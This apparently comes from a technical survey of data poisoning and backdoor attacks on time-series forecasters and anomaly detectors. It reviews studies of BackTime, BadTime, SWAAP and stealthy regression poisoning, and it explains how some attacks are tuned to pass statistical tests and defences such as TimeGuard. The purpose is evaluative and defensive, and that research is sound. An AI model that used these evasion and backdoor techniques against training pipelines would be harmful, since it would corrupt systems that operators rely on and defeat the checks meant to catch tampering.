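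The detectors that performed best on clean data often performed worst on contaminated data. With 1% contamination, the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.848 to 0.335. A nearest-neighbour detector is vulnerable because a few attack readings in its training set can make similar attacks look normal. The test may exaggerate this weakness, because Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. An attack reading in the training set could so have been recorded one second before an attack reading in the test set.

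PCA lost little here, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues had reduced a PCA detector almost to guessing. The most likely reason is that Ozbek and colleagues added existing attack readings, while Rubinstein and colleagues designed their poison to exploit PCA's reliance on variance. Ozbek and colleagues also reset every threshold using clean, labelled data, so their results measure the damage to the model but not to the threshold.

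The kind of contamination matters as much as the amount. *COMET* (2026) put artificial anomalies into 5%, 10% and 25% of the training steps and attributed its detector's resistance partly to the anomalies being sparse and varied. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) tested contamination of 10% to 50% and found little effect on some datasets, where the anomalies were mostly erratic spikes. On other datasets, the contamination inflated the detector's estimate of normal variance and made anomalies harder to find. According to *IMPACT* (2026), detectors trained on contaminated data tend to miss test anomalies that resemble the contamination. BackTime's poison repeats one target pattern hundreds of times, so a detector could easily learn it as normal. Tests with sparse, varied anomalies probably understate that risk.

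Some newer detectors try to limit the damage during training. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of suspicious samples. *RoCA* (2025) describes other methods that either drop samples with high errors and retrain, or use those samples as examples of anomalies. All of these methods depend on the poison looking unusual at some point in training, which a faint, frequent pattern may never do.

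### Separating a damaged model from a shifted threshold

To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator can fit the same detector once to the original series and once to the poisoned one, then use both to score the poisoned series. The comparison should use the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise a detector that has stopped raising alarms of any kind could look as if it had lost its ability to recognise poison. These invented results show the difference:

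| Detector fitted to | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | Set for 5% false alarms | 20% | 5% |
| Poisoned series | Calculated from the poisoned series | 70% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned series | Reset for 5% false alarms | 35% | 5% |

The miss rate rises by 50 percentage points, 15 from the damaged model and 35 from the shifted threshold. An evaluator can reset the threshold because they know which steps are clean. A defender usually doesn't know this and would face the 70% miss rate. A robust threshold might recover some of the 35 points, but none of the 15 caused by the damaged model.

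Evaluators should test a detector at several levels of contamination and report each level as a share of the final training data. Several levels are needed because some detectors fail at 1% and others hardly change at 10%. The share should be of the final data because adding poisoned readings equal to 10% of the clean set, for example, makes them 9.1% of the total.

If the operator retrains regularly, the evaluator should report the miss rate after each retraining, along with how much poison was added and how much the filter removed. The evaluator should also run the same schedule on unpoisoned data, because traffic on a real network changes from week to week and a detector's miss rate can rise without any attack.

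## Measuring effectiveness and stealth together

An attacker can usually make poison harder to detect by weakening it, for example by altering fewer readings or altering them by less. A strong effect in one table of a paper and poor detection in another show that an attack is both effective and stealthy only if both tables describe the same poison. Even then, they describe only one strength of attack. An evaluator has to measure both properties on the same poison at several strengths to find out how much effect an attacker must give up to make the poison harder to detect.

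### BackTime at different injection rates

Lin and colleagues varied the strength of BackTime on PEMS03 by changing its two injection rates. Poisoning more time steps made the attack stronger, as measured by a lower target error. The attack still worked at a temporal rate of 1.5%, half the standard rate. Lowering the rate to this level reduces the number of poisoning events from about 470 to 235, and the largest possible share of altered time steps on an attacked channel from 33% to 16.5%.

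As Lin and colleagues poisoned more channels, the attack first became stronger and then weaker. They suggest that more poisoned data makes the backdoor easier to learn, but that the model also has to learn the target pattern on more channels, whose relationships are more complicated. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the added channels may be harder to attack and raise the average target error.

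Once an attack's effect has peaked, altering more data reduces that effect. A trade-off curve should leave out settings past the peak unless they make the attack harder to detect.

Lin and colleagues give detector scores for only one setting, so their results don't show whether BackTime is harder to detect at 1.5% than at 3%. The AUC might hardly change, because a detector trained on clean data scores each stretch largely independently of the others. But the chance of finding at least one event could change a lot. If an inspector has a 1% chance of recognising each event, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 99% with 470 events, 91% with 235 and about 40% with 50. An evaluator should therefore specify whether a detection rate refers to readings, events or whole series.

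### Trigger size and success in network traffic

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila et al., 2023) tests an attack on classifiers that separate malicious network traffic from benign traffic. The attacker adds a set of connections, called a trigger, to benign traffic in the training data, so that malicious traffic with the same connections later passes as benign. The paper plots the trigger's size against its success, and larger triggers tended to succeed more often.

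Severi and colleagues also tried two ways of making the trigger less conspicuous. One removed every unnecessary connection from the trigger. The other used a statistical model to generate connections that resemble benign traffic. The generated triggers were the smallest, and they succeeded about as often as the full ones. Against a neural network, removing connections cut the success rate from about 0.7 to 0.4.

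The study measured detection at only one poisoning rate, 1% of the training points. The detector was an isolation forest. The table shows the area under its precision–recall curve for three versions of the attack, which differ in how the attacker chose the traffic features to manipulate.

| Trigger | Features chosen by entropy | By SHAP, for gradient boosting | By SHAP, for a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
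| Full | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Reduced | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Generated | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.052 |

The generated triggers were the smallest but never the hardest to detect, so trigger size is a poor substitute for a detection test. Severi and colleagues conclude from the isolation forest's low scores that the poison is highly inconspicuous. But if 1% of the inspected points were poisoned, those scores were roughly four to ten times the 0.01 or so that a random detector would get.

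How strong an attack must be also depends on the model it targets. Against gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, all three triggers had success rates above 0.8 once the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data. Against a classifier whose features came from an autoencoder, the success rate was 0.066 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.634 at 10%. An attacker facing that classifier would need to poison far more of the data than the detection test covered.

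### Expected effect when the defender discards detected data

Suppose the defender discards the whole series after detecting poison, so a detected attack has no effect. An evaluator can then combine the two measures:

Expected effect = effect if undetected × (1 − chance of detection)

The table applies this formula to an invented attack at three strengths.

| Strength | Effect if undetected | Chance of detection | Expected effect |
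|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.285 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Strong | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.255 |

The medium attack has the largest expected effect. The strong one would overtake it only if its chance of detection fell below about 0.44.

The example also shows that testing a defence against only one attack strength can overstate its benefit. Against the strong attack, screening the data cuts the effect from 0.85 to 0.255, a reduction of 70%. But an attacker who knows about the screening can switch to medium strength and achieve an effect of 0.48, which is only 44% below the original 0.85.

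The chance of detection in this formula is the chance that the defender rejects the whole series, so an AUC or the share of flagged time steps can't replace it. To estimate it, an evaluator has to run the complete screening procedure on many separately poisoned series, and on clean ones to count false rejections. The formula doesn't apply if the defender deletes only the suspicious parts of a series. In that case, the evaluator should train a model on the remaining data and measure the attack's effect directly.

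### An attacker who weighs damage against detection

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack with adjustable stealth and measured the damage that remained after a defence. They studied regression, which predicts a number from several features, such as the interest rate on a loan from details of the borrower. The attacker wants to make all predictions worse and chooses poisoned points that maximise

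α × damage − (1 − α) × risk

Damage is the model's error on clean validation data, and risk is the attacker's estimate of how conspicuous the poisoned points are. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at α = 0.1 the attacker prioritizes stealth over damage.

The risk depends on how far a poisoned point lies from the predictions of a model trained on clean data. Clean points also differ from these predictions, typically by about σ, the standard deviation of the model's errors. For a single point at distance r, the risk is (r² − σ²)² / 4. With σ = 1, it is 0.25 at distance 0, zero at distance 1, 2.25 at distance 2 and 16 at distance 3. The risk is therefore lowest when a poisoned point is about as far from the predictions as a typical clean point.

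Damage and risk are on different scales, so one can outweigh the other. Without normalisation, in a synthetic example, α = 1 produced extreme outliers, while 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 all produced points among the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by the highest risk the attack reaches at α = 1, and the damage by the model's error just before the attacker adds the current batch of poison. With normalisation, lowering α moved the points gradually towards the clean data. But α is still only a setting of the attack, and the same α may lead to different detection rates on different datasets.

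They tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, poisoning up to 45% of the training points. Without a defence, the error rose with α, as expected. The attacker did not know which of three defences the victim would use:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the points with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression keeps every point but limits the influence of large errors.
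- SEVER removes points that pull the model unusually strongly in a shared direction.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the percentage by which each defence reduced the model's error, so a negative percentage means that the defence increased it. At α = 0.1, most of the defences increased the error. Huber regression did poorly at every α on all the datasets except appliances. Even at α = 1, where the poison is most conspicuous, some defences reduced the error only when the poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased it above that.

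TRIM fails because it assumes that poisoned points have the largest errors. With enough poison, the model shifts towards the poisoned points until the clean ones have larger errors, so TRIM discards clean data and keeps poison. In a synthetic example, it began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it removed exactly as many points as the attacker had poisoned.

The defences' settings may explain some of the harm in the main experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER to reject 40% of the training points, however many were poisoned. At the lowest poisoning rate, 7.5%, a defence that removed every poisoned point would still have discarded clean points making up 32.5% of the training set. Running each defence on unpoisoned data shows how much of the harm comes from discarding clean points.

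A percentage can also hide which attack leaves the victim worse off, as these invented errors show:

| Attack | Error without defence | Error with defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −25% |

The defence makes the stealthy attack more damaging, but the conspicuous attack still leaves a larger error. Evaluators should therefore report the errors as well as the percentages.

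### What a random split leaves untested

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data at random, not by time. They argue that a split by time would make it hard to tell the attack's damage from the effects of natural changes in the data. An evaluator can separate the two by training one model on the poisoned data and another on the unpoisoned version of the same period, then testing both on the same later period. The difference between their errors is the effect of the poison.

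Because this study splits its data at random, it leaves several features of time series untested. Each poisoned point in the study is a separate training example, whereas one false reading in a forecasting series enters dozens of windows. In a time series, a value that looks ordinary by itself can also stand out against the readings around it. A defence must also distinguish poison from seasons, holidays and lasting changes, which a random split spreads evenly over the training and test data. The results show that these defences can fail against stealthy poison, but the 15% and 24% limits may not carry over to forecasting.

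*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar weighting to data recorded in sequence. Its attack, SWAAP, targets world models, which predict how a robot or simulation will respond to an action so that an agent can plan ahead. SWAAP first searches for a model that predicts almost correctly but leads the agent to plan badly. It then alters a limited share of the recorded outcomes so that training moves the victim's model towards the harmful one.

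Hu and colleagues looked for signs of the SWAAP attack before, during and after training. One of their tests before training used a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up excess errors over successive steps and so can detect a run of errors that are each too small to raise an alarm. SWAAP greatly reduced performance and evaded the defences they tried, but they did not adapt those defences to the attack.

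Comparing neighbouring records is a simpler check than running an anomaly detector. Each record contains a current state, an action and the next state, and the next state should match the current state in the following record. In SWAAP's basic form, the attacker changes only the next state, so this comparison could expose the poison. Hu and colleagues also designed a version that changes both records so that they still match, which is a fairer test of stealth on sequential data.

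### Statistical tests on a linear system

In a linear dynamical system, the effect of poison and the traces it leaves follow from the same equation. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied systems whose next state depends on the current state and a control input. With one state x and one input u, the system is

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + w_t

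where w_t is random noise. For example, x might be the temperature of a room and u the power of its heater. The operator estimates a and b by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the difference between the recorded next state and the one the fitted equation predicts.

If the attacker adds Δx_t to the recorded states and Δu_t to the recorded inputs, the poisoned data still obey the equation with the true a and b, but with different noise:

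w′_t = w_t + Δx_{t+1} − a·Δx_t − b·Δu_t

For a system without a control input, the error in the estimate of a is Σ x′_t w′_t / Σ x′_t², where x′_t is the poisoned state and w′_t is the altered noise. The attacker can increase this error by making the altered noise rise and fall with the poisoned state, or by making the poisoned state vary less, which shrinks the denominator.

Russo examined several tests that could reveal such an attack, including an F-test. In an example with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the attacker replaces the recorded inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. The false inputs look normal on their own, but they are unrelated to the states, so the estimate of b tends to zero. At the usual 5% significance level, an F-statistic above about 3.9 indicates that the input helps predict the next state.

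| Standard deviation of the noise | Time steps | F, clean data | F, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29.05 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 233.35 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

At a noise level of 1, the test clearly separates clean data from poisoned data. At a noise level of 10, even the clean data fall far short of 3.9, so a low result is no longer evidence of poisoning.

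Another test checks the size of the residuals. Russo proved that poison unrelated to the noise cannot lower the expected sum of squared residuals, and such poison normally raises it. In the example system with a noise level of 1, adding random offsets with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the states would raise the variance of the residuals by about 36%. Over 500 time steps, chance typically changes the estimated variance by only about 6%. An operator who knows the normal noise level would easily notice the increase, but anyone else might conclude that the system is just noisy.

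Correlation between neighbouring residuals can also reveal poison, because a false state enters the equation twice, first as the next state and then as the current one. If the attacker raises one state by 1, the implied noise rises by 1 at one step and falls by 0.7 at the next. Ordinary noise has no such correlation between neighbouring steps.

These tests can detect an attack even when the size of its changes is limited. Russo first designed an attack that maximized the residuals while limiting the total change relative to the original data. On a system with four state variables, the residual-size test easily detected it, even when the changes were small.

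Russo then designed an attack that maximises the error in the estimated coefficients but limits its effect on the tests. It could change the data, the sum of squared residuals, the F-statistic and the residual correlations at 25 time lags by at most a set percentage, the same for each. With a limit of 5%, the error in the coefficients was more than twice as large as under the earlier attack, and the test statistics showed no sign of an anomaly. The comparison is rough because the earlier attack used 200 time steps of data and the later one used 500.

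Russo designed the attack to pass these tests, so it might still fail others. An outlier check that was not part of the design also found nothing. However, with looser limits the typical residual became smaller while the number of sharp peaks increased, so a test of the largest residuals might work better than one based on the sum of all residuals. Russo tried five limits from 1% to 10%, so the results show how the attack's effect changes as the tests tolerate larger deviations. The search for each attack may also have missed stronger ones that would pass the same tests.

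### Comparing two attacks at the same detection rate

To compare two attacks fairly, an evaluator can find the effect that each achieves at the same detection rate:

1. Choose the screening procedure and set its thresholds so that it rejects, for example, 5% of clean series.
2. Poison the same data with both attacks at several strengths, and repeat each setting with different random seeds.
3. For each setting, record how often the procedure rejects the poisoned series.
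4. Train the same models on the same poisoned series and measure the implanted effect, including in the series that the procedure rejected.
5. Plot effect against detection rate for each attack, and compare the two curves at the same detection rate.

Suppose attack A is the invented attack from the earlier example. Attack B, also invented, has effects of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75 at detection rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives these effects:

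| Detection rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 |

At their strongest settings, A has an effect of 0.85 and B has an effect of 0.75, but an attacker who can accept only a 10% chance of detection would do better with B. At a 20% chance of detection, the difference between the two attacks is too small to mean much without many repetitions. With 20 poisoned series per setting, a measured detection rate of 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

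Xiang and colleagues compared BackTime and BadTime at one main setting each, so their results can't be used to plot a curve of effect against stealth for either attack. On ETTh1, BadTime had a stronger effect than BackTime at these settings and was harder for both detectors to detect. This comparison is uncertain because they ran the detectors on a poisoned series for BackTime but only on triggered inputs for BadTime.

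An evaluator with several detectors can draw a separate curve for each, or combine them into one procedure that rejects a series when any detector flags it. The combined procedure needs stricter thresholds to keep its false rejection rate at 5%. If the attacker knows the procedure, the evaluator also has to redesign the poison to evade it at every attack strength, because a curve for an attacker who ignores the detectors would overstate how well the defence works.

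## Testing defences that clean the data, the training or the model

An operator who rejects every suspicious series may have nothing left to train on. Other defences try to train a safe model on poisoned data, repair a model that already has a backdoor, or catch triggers in live inputs. To test a defence that changes the model, an evaluator remeasures the clean and target errors with the defence in place. A good defence keeps the clean error low and raises the target error, because triggers should no longer bring the forecast close to the target pattern.

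### Thirteen defences and the clean data they need

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen defences from classification to forecasting.

| Defence | When it acts | What it does | Needs clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Before training | Removes windows that are outliers in a model's internal representations | No |
| TED, TED++ | Before training | Remove windows whose nearest neighbours change unusually from layer to layer | Yes |
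| ABL | During training | Finds windows that the model learns suspiciously fast, then makes it unlearn them | No |
| ESTI | During training | Splits windows by their training loss and isolates the suspicious ones | Yes |
| PDB | During training | Plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | After training | Continues training on clean data | Yes |
| Fine-pruning | After training | Removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes | Yes |
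| NAD | After training | Fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate it | Yes |
| IMS | After training | Searches for input changes that act like a trigger, and masks parts of the model | Yes |
| STRIP | In use | Mixes the input with clean windows and flags forecasts that vary too little | Yes |
| TeCo | In use | Corrupts the input in several ways and flags inconsistent reactions | No |
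| IBD-PSC | In use | Rescales some of the model's parameters and flags forecasts that stay too stable | Yes |

A defender in the BackTime setting usually lacks clean data, and only Spectral, ABL and TeCo need none. For fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues supplied clean versions of 5% of the training windows, or about 785 windows on PEMS03.

The study used three datasets (PEMS03, weather data and ETTm1) and three forecasting models (FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM). The three main attacks were BackTime, a fixed random trigger, and a version of FreqBack that learns one trigger for all poisoning events. All the attacks used the standard injection rates, and the models forecast 12 steps from the previous 12.

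### False wins and the FDER score

A high target error does not prove that a defence worked, because a forecaster that has become inaccurate overall also misses the target pattern. Nguyen and colleagues call such results false wins. On weather data poisoned by BackTime, for example, TED raised the average target error by 53%, from 15.913 to 24.410, but it also raised the clean error by 36%, from 10.768 to 14.682. Most of the change came from TimesNet, whose target error rose by 95% and clean error by 76%. On SimpleTM, the target error hardly changed.

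To penalise false wins, the study combines both errors in a Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER):

Target gain = 1 − (target error without the defence / target error with it)

Clean loss = 1 − (clean error without the defence / clean error with it)

FDER = (target gain − clean loss + 1) / 2

If the target gain or the clean loss is negative, it counts as zero. On PEMS03, the study's own defence, TimeGuard, raised BackTime's target error from 14.201 to 39.303 and the clean error from 17.607 to 18.048:

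Target gain = 1 − 14.201 / 39.303 = 0.639

Clean loss = 1 − 17.607 / 18.048 = 0.024

FDER = (0.639 − 0.024 + 1) / 2 = 0.807

The paper reports 0.808 because it calculates a score for each forecasting model and then averages them. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so results should be compared with 0.5 rather than zero. TED's false win on weather data scores only 0.539.

The rule about negative values can hide a harmful result. With FEDformer on weather data, ESTI lowered BackTime's target error from 8.020 to 4.855, so triggered forecasts came closer to the attacker's target. The clean error also fell, and ESTI scored 0.500, the same score as using no defence.

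FDER also doesn't compare the defended model with a clean one, so it keeps rising with the target error even after the backdoor is gone. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, clean models had target errors of 28.63 to 39.86 on PEMS03 for inputs without a trigger. TimeGuard's target error against BackTime, 39.303, is near the top of that range. Against the random trigger, its target error was 104.677, which gave a higher FDER of 0.868. A forecast that far from the target pattern is probably also far from the true future, so the trigger may still spoil the forecast even though it no longer produces the attacker's pattern. Evaluators should also report the error against the true future on triggered inputs, and test a clean model with the same triggers.

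### Results on PEMS03

The table shows the results against BackTime, averaged over the three forecasting models.

| Defence | Clean error | Target error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 | – |
| Spectral | 18.67 | 15.25 | 0.539 |
| TED | 18.61 | 13.95 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | 18.57 | 14.54 | 0.513 |
| ABL | 18.76 | 14.48 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | 19.22 | 15.90 | 0.532 |
| PDB | 18.97 | 22.40 | 0.639 |
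| Fine-tuning | 18.93 | 18.20 | 0.594 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.69 | 19.74 | 0.623 |
| NAD | 18.58 | 18.16 | 0.600 |
| IMS | 18.42 | 14.35 | 0.509 |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 | 0.808 |

Apart from TimeGuard, only PDB, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD clearly weakened the backdoor. All four use clean data, but so do TED, TED++, ESTI and IMS, which had little effect.

PDB trains the model to shift its forecast by a known amount whenever the defender's own pattern is in the input. When the model is in use, the defender adds this pattern to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. PDB's result is optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues fitted the pattern to the length of the attacker's trigger, which they acknowledge a real defender would not know. Without this knowledge, PDB performs much worse.

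They also tried several settings for many of the defences, and for Spectral they kept the one that performed best. A defender who doesn't know the target pattern can't measure target error, so can't choose a setting this way.

The results for TimesNet may be unfair to the older defences. All ten of the older defences that produce a new model raised TimesNet's clean error, from 19.46 to between 21.8 and 23.0, an increase of 12% to 18%. It would be surprising if such different methods all did nearly the same damage. In another experiment in the same paper, an undefended TimesNet trained on PEMS03 under BackTime had a clean error of 22.04. Much of the apparent damage could therefore come from differences between training runs.

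### Evidence diluted across channels

Nguyen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a mismatch between what the attacker changes and what the defence checks. BackTime poisons about 107 of the 358 channels in PEMS03, but Spectral, TED and TED++ keep or discard whole windows.

Suppose a detector gives each channel in a window a suspicion score, averaging 1.0 on clean channels and 1.5 on poisoned ones, and uses the mean as the window's score. If 30% of the channels are poisoned, the window scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15. If ordinary windows score between 0.8 and 1.2, because rush hours and quiet nights affect all the sensors together, the poisoned window does not stand out. A detector that scored channels separately might have flagged the poisoned ones.

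Whole-window decisions are also wasteful. Discarding a poisoned window removes the 251 channels that were clean along with the 107 that were not.

IMS has a similar problem. It searches for a pattern that acts like the trigger, but when it searches all the channels at once, most of them contribute nothing useful, and it can produce a faint pattern spread across the whole input.

The study supports this explanation by comparing how closely windows resemble one another. In weather data poisoned by BackTime, poisoned windows had unusually close neighbours on the attacked channels but not on the others. Poisoning every channel would be a more direct test, since Spectral and TED should then improve if dilution was limiting them. The study did this in one experiment, but with only PDB and TimeGuard as defences.

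### Poisoned windows with ordinary training loss

ABL and ESTI rely on training loss, the error that the model makes on each training example. Their average FDER on PEMS03 was 0.497 over the random trigger and BackTime. The likely reason is that poison affects training loss differently in forecasting:

1. In classification, a poisoned example pairs a trigger with a false label. A network can learn this shortcut quickly, so the example's loss falls sooner than that of clean examples, and ABL treats the early low-loss examples as suspects.
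2. In forecasting, the model outputs numbers instead of choosing a class, and the target pattern stays near the recent readings. Forecasting it may be no easier or harder than forecasting ordinary traffic.
3. Overlapping windows blur the difference further. Some contain the target pattern in their future but no complete trigger in their history, so the model has little warning of the pattern and the loss stays high. A single poisoning event can therefore produce windows with low loss and windows with high loss.
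4. As training continues, any early difference disappears. In a FEDformer model trained on poisoned weather data, the losses of poisoned and clean windows converged within the first few epochs, or passes through the training data.

### Detecting triggers in live inputs

STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC score each input before the operator uses the forecast, without changing the model. The table shows their AUCs, averaged over the three forecasting models.

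| Dataset | Attack | STRIP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random trigger | 0.518 | 0.563 | 0.364 |
| PEMS03 | BackTime | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.486 |
| Weather | Random trigger | 0.300 | 0.581 | 0.317 |
| Weather | BackTime | 0.497 | 0.547 | 0.390 |
| ETTm1 | Random trigger | 0.490 | 0.614 | 0.378 |
| ETTm1 | BackTime | 0.477 | 0.524 | 0.486 |

Against BackTime, eight of the nine average AUCs lie within 0.05 of chance, but the AUCs for individual models vary more. On weather data, for example, TeCo had an AUC of 0.770 with SimpleTM but 0.442 with FEDformer and 0.431 with TimesNet.

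An AUC far below 0.5 can also be informative. IBD-PSC rescales the model's parameters and treats unusually stable forecasts as a sign of a trigger. With SimpleTM on weather data, its AUC for the random trigger was 0.047, so forecasts from triggered inputs were usually less stable than those from clean inputs. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.953. But with TimesNet the AUC was 0.573, and reversing the ranking would lower it to 0.427. A defender would need known triggered examples to find out whether stable or unstable forecasts indicate a trigger in a particular model.

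Nguyen and colleagues also object to the extra computing time. Forecasting alone took 2.5 seconds for 200 inputs from PEMS03, compared with 9.9 seconds with IBD-PSC, 38 with TeCo and 278 with STRIP. But even STRIP needs only about 1.4 seconds per input, and new traffic readings arrive every five minutes, so speed is a much smaller problem on this dataset than poor detection.

### How TimeGuard chooses what to learn from

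TimeGuard acts during training and needs no clean data. It decides separately for each channel of each window whether the model should learn from it. The trusted combinations form a pool, which starts small and grows:

1. Train a second model for 10 epochs to work backwards, estimating the history from the future. The attacker has taught the trigger to predict the target pattern, but nothing makes the target pattern predict the trigger. On each channel, keep the 20% of windows with the lowest backward error.
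2. Measure how closely each window resembles its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours on the same channel. Poisoned windows tend to have very close neighbours because they repeat the same target pattern. Keep the 20% of windows that resemble their neighbours least.
3. Put the windows that pass both tests into the pool. If the tests were independent, this would be about 4% of the windows on each channel.
4. Train the forecaster on the pool for 10 epochs. The model still receives every channel's history, but errors on channels outside the pool don't count, so training does not push it towards those values.
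5. Train for 90 more epochs while expanding the pool from 20% to 50% of the windows on each channel. At each update, first shortlist the windows that look least like those outside the pool, then admit the ones on the shortlist with the lowest loss.

The similarity measure is a correlation that gives most weight to the readings near the boundary between history and future, where the trigger meets the target pattern. A reading four steps from the boundary has 14% of the full weight.

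Nguyen and colleagues justify looking for similar windows with a theorem about a simplified forecaster, which averages the outputs of the training windows and gives more weight to those that resemble the input. For a triggered input, the distance between its forecast and the attacker's target is at most

(N_b · M · ε) / (N_p · e^(−γσ²)) + L · σ

Here N_p is the number of poisoned training windows and N_b is the number of other training windows. The triggered input is typically a distance σ from the poisoned training inputs, and its greatest similarity to any other training input is ε. The other windows' outputs differ from the target by at most M. The target changes with the input at rate L, and similarity fades with distance at rate γ.

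Both terms shrink as σ falls, so poisoned inputs that closely resemble the triggered one help the attack. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error. The actual error can be small even when the limit is large, so the theorem does not prove that an attack with more varied poison will fail.

### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

To find out what each part contributes, Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard and repeated the tests on PEMS03.

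| Version | FDER, random trigger | FDER, BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TimeGuard | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Judging whole windows instead of channels | 0.478 | 0.507 |
| No backward test | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| No similarity test for the starting pool | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Neither test for the starting pool | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| Expanding the pool by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |

Judging whole windows removed all the benefit, which is the study's best evidence that diluted signals matter. The paper calls the two tests for the starting pool critical, but removing both lowered the FDER by less than 0.02. The similarity check during later training matters much more than those tests.

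Without that check, the result depended heavily on the forecasting model. Under BackTime, FEDformer's FDER fell to 0.454, with a target error below that of the undefended model, while SimpleTM's FDER was still 0.776. Training loss can therefore be a useful signal on some models, at least when the defence judges channels separately.

TimeGuard's advantage was smaller on other data. Against BackTime on weather data, TimeGuard scored 0.874 and PDB scored 0.827. On ETTm1 they scored 0.652 and 0.648, and TimeGuard raised the clean error by 14%. With FEDformer on ETTm1, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.687 and TimeGuard scored 0.582, but fine-tuning had clean data to work with.

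Training with TimeGuard took 1.6 times as long as ordinary training on PEMS03 and 3.5 times as long on a traffic dataset with 2,352 channels. On the larger dataset, it raised SimpleTM's clean error by 22%.

The study also tested TimeGuard on BadTime's trigger, but wrote the trigger into the training data instead of giving the attacker control of training. The paper reports an average FDER of 0.847 for TimeGuard and 0.715 for PDB, but applying the formula to the errors in the same table gives TimeGuard about 0.73. TimeGuard's three printed scores for the forecasting models are identical to those in the FreqBack results, which suggests a copying mistake. Based on the published errors, TimeGuard and PDB removed about the same amount of the backdoor, but TimeGuard had the lower clean error.

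TimeGuard worked less well against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the poison to it. Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime so that its poisoned windows looked less alike and were easier to forecast backwards. Without a defence, the modified attack was slightly weaker than ordinary BackTime, with a target error of 15.343 instead of 14.201. With TimeGuard, its target error was 30.575 instead of 39.303, and the FDER was 0.744 instead of 0.808. This is only one adaptive attack, and a stronger one may exist.

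### How much of a backdoor a repair removes

In the BadTime setting, the victim receives a finished model, so TimeGuard would come too late, but the victim does have clean data. Xiang and colleagues tested how much of it a repair would need. They measured success with the removal rate, which uses the target errors of three models:

Removal rate = (defended − backdoored) / (clean − backdoored)

On ETTh1, the backdoored TimesNet had a target error of 0.336, compared with 0.781 for a clean model. If a repair raised the target error to 0.600, the removal rate would be (0.600 − 0.336) / (0.781 − 0.336) = 59%. At 0% the backdoor is intact, and at 100% the repaired model misses the target pattern by as much as a clean model does.

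They compared three repairs on TimesNet. Pruning removed the 90% of channels in the model's last block that were least active on clean inputs. These channels are internal features of the network, not sensors. Fine-tuning retrained the whole model for 10 epochs on clean data, and fine-pruning did both. The table shows removal rates, averaged over three random seeds, for each share of the training data that the victim used.

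| Dataset | Training data used | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 67.9% |
| ETTh1 | 10% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| ETTh1 | 20% | 34.2% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| ETTh1 | 50% | 34.2% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 5% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 53.5% |
| ETTm1 | 10% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 69.4% |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 28.4% | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| ETTm1 | 50% | 28.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
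| Weather | 5% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Weather | 10% | 12.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| Weather | 20% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| Weather | 50% | 12.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |

Pruning relies on the backdoor using parts of the network that clean inputs leave idle. Xiang and colleagues suggest that pruning fails against BadTime because the attack builds its trigger from real stretches of data, which activate the same parts as ordinary inputs. More data did not help pruning, presumably because even 5% was enough to rank the channels. With half the weather training data, fine-tuning alone removed 94.5% of the backdoor, while pruning before fine-tuning (fine-pruning) removed only 62.0%.

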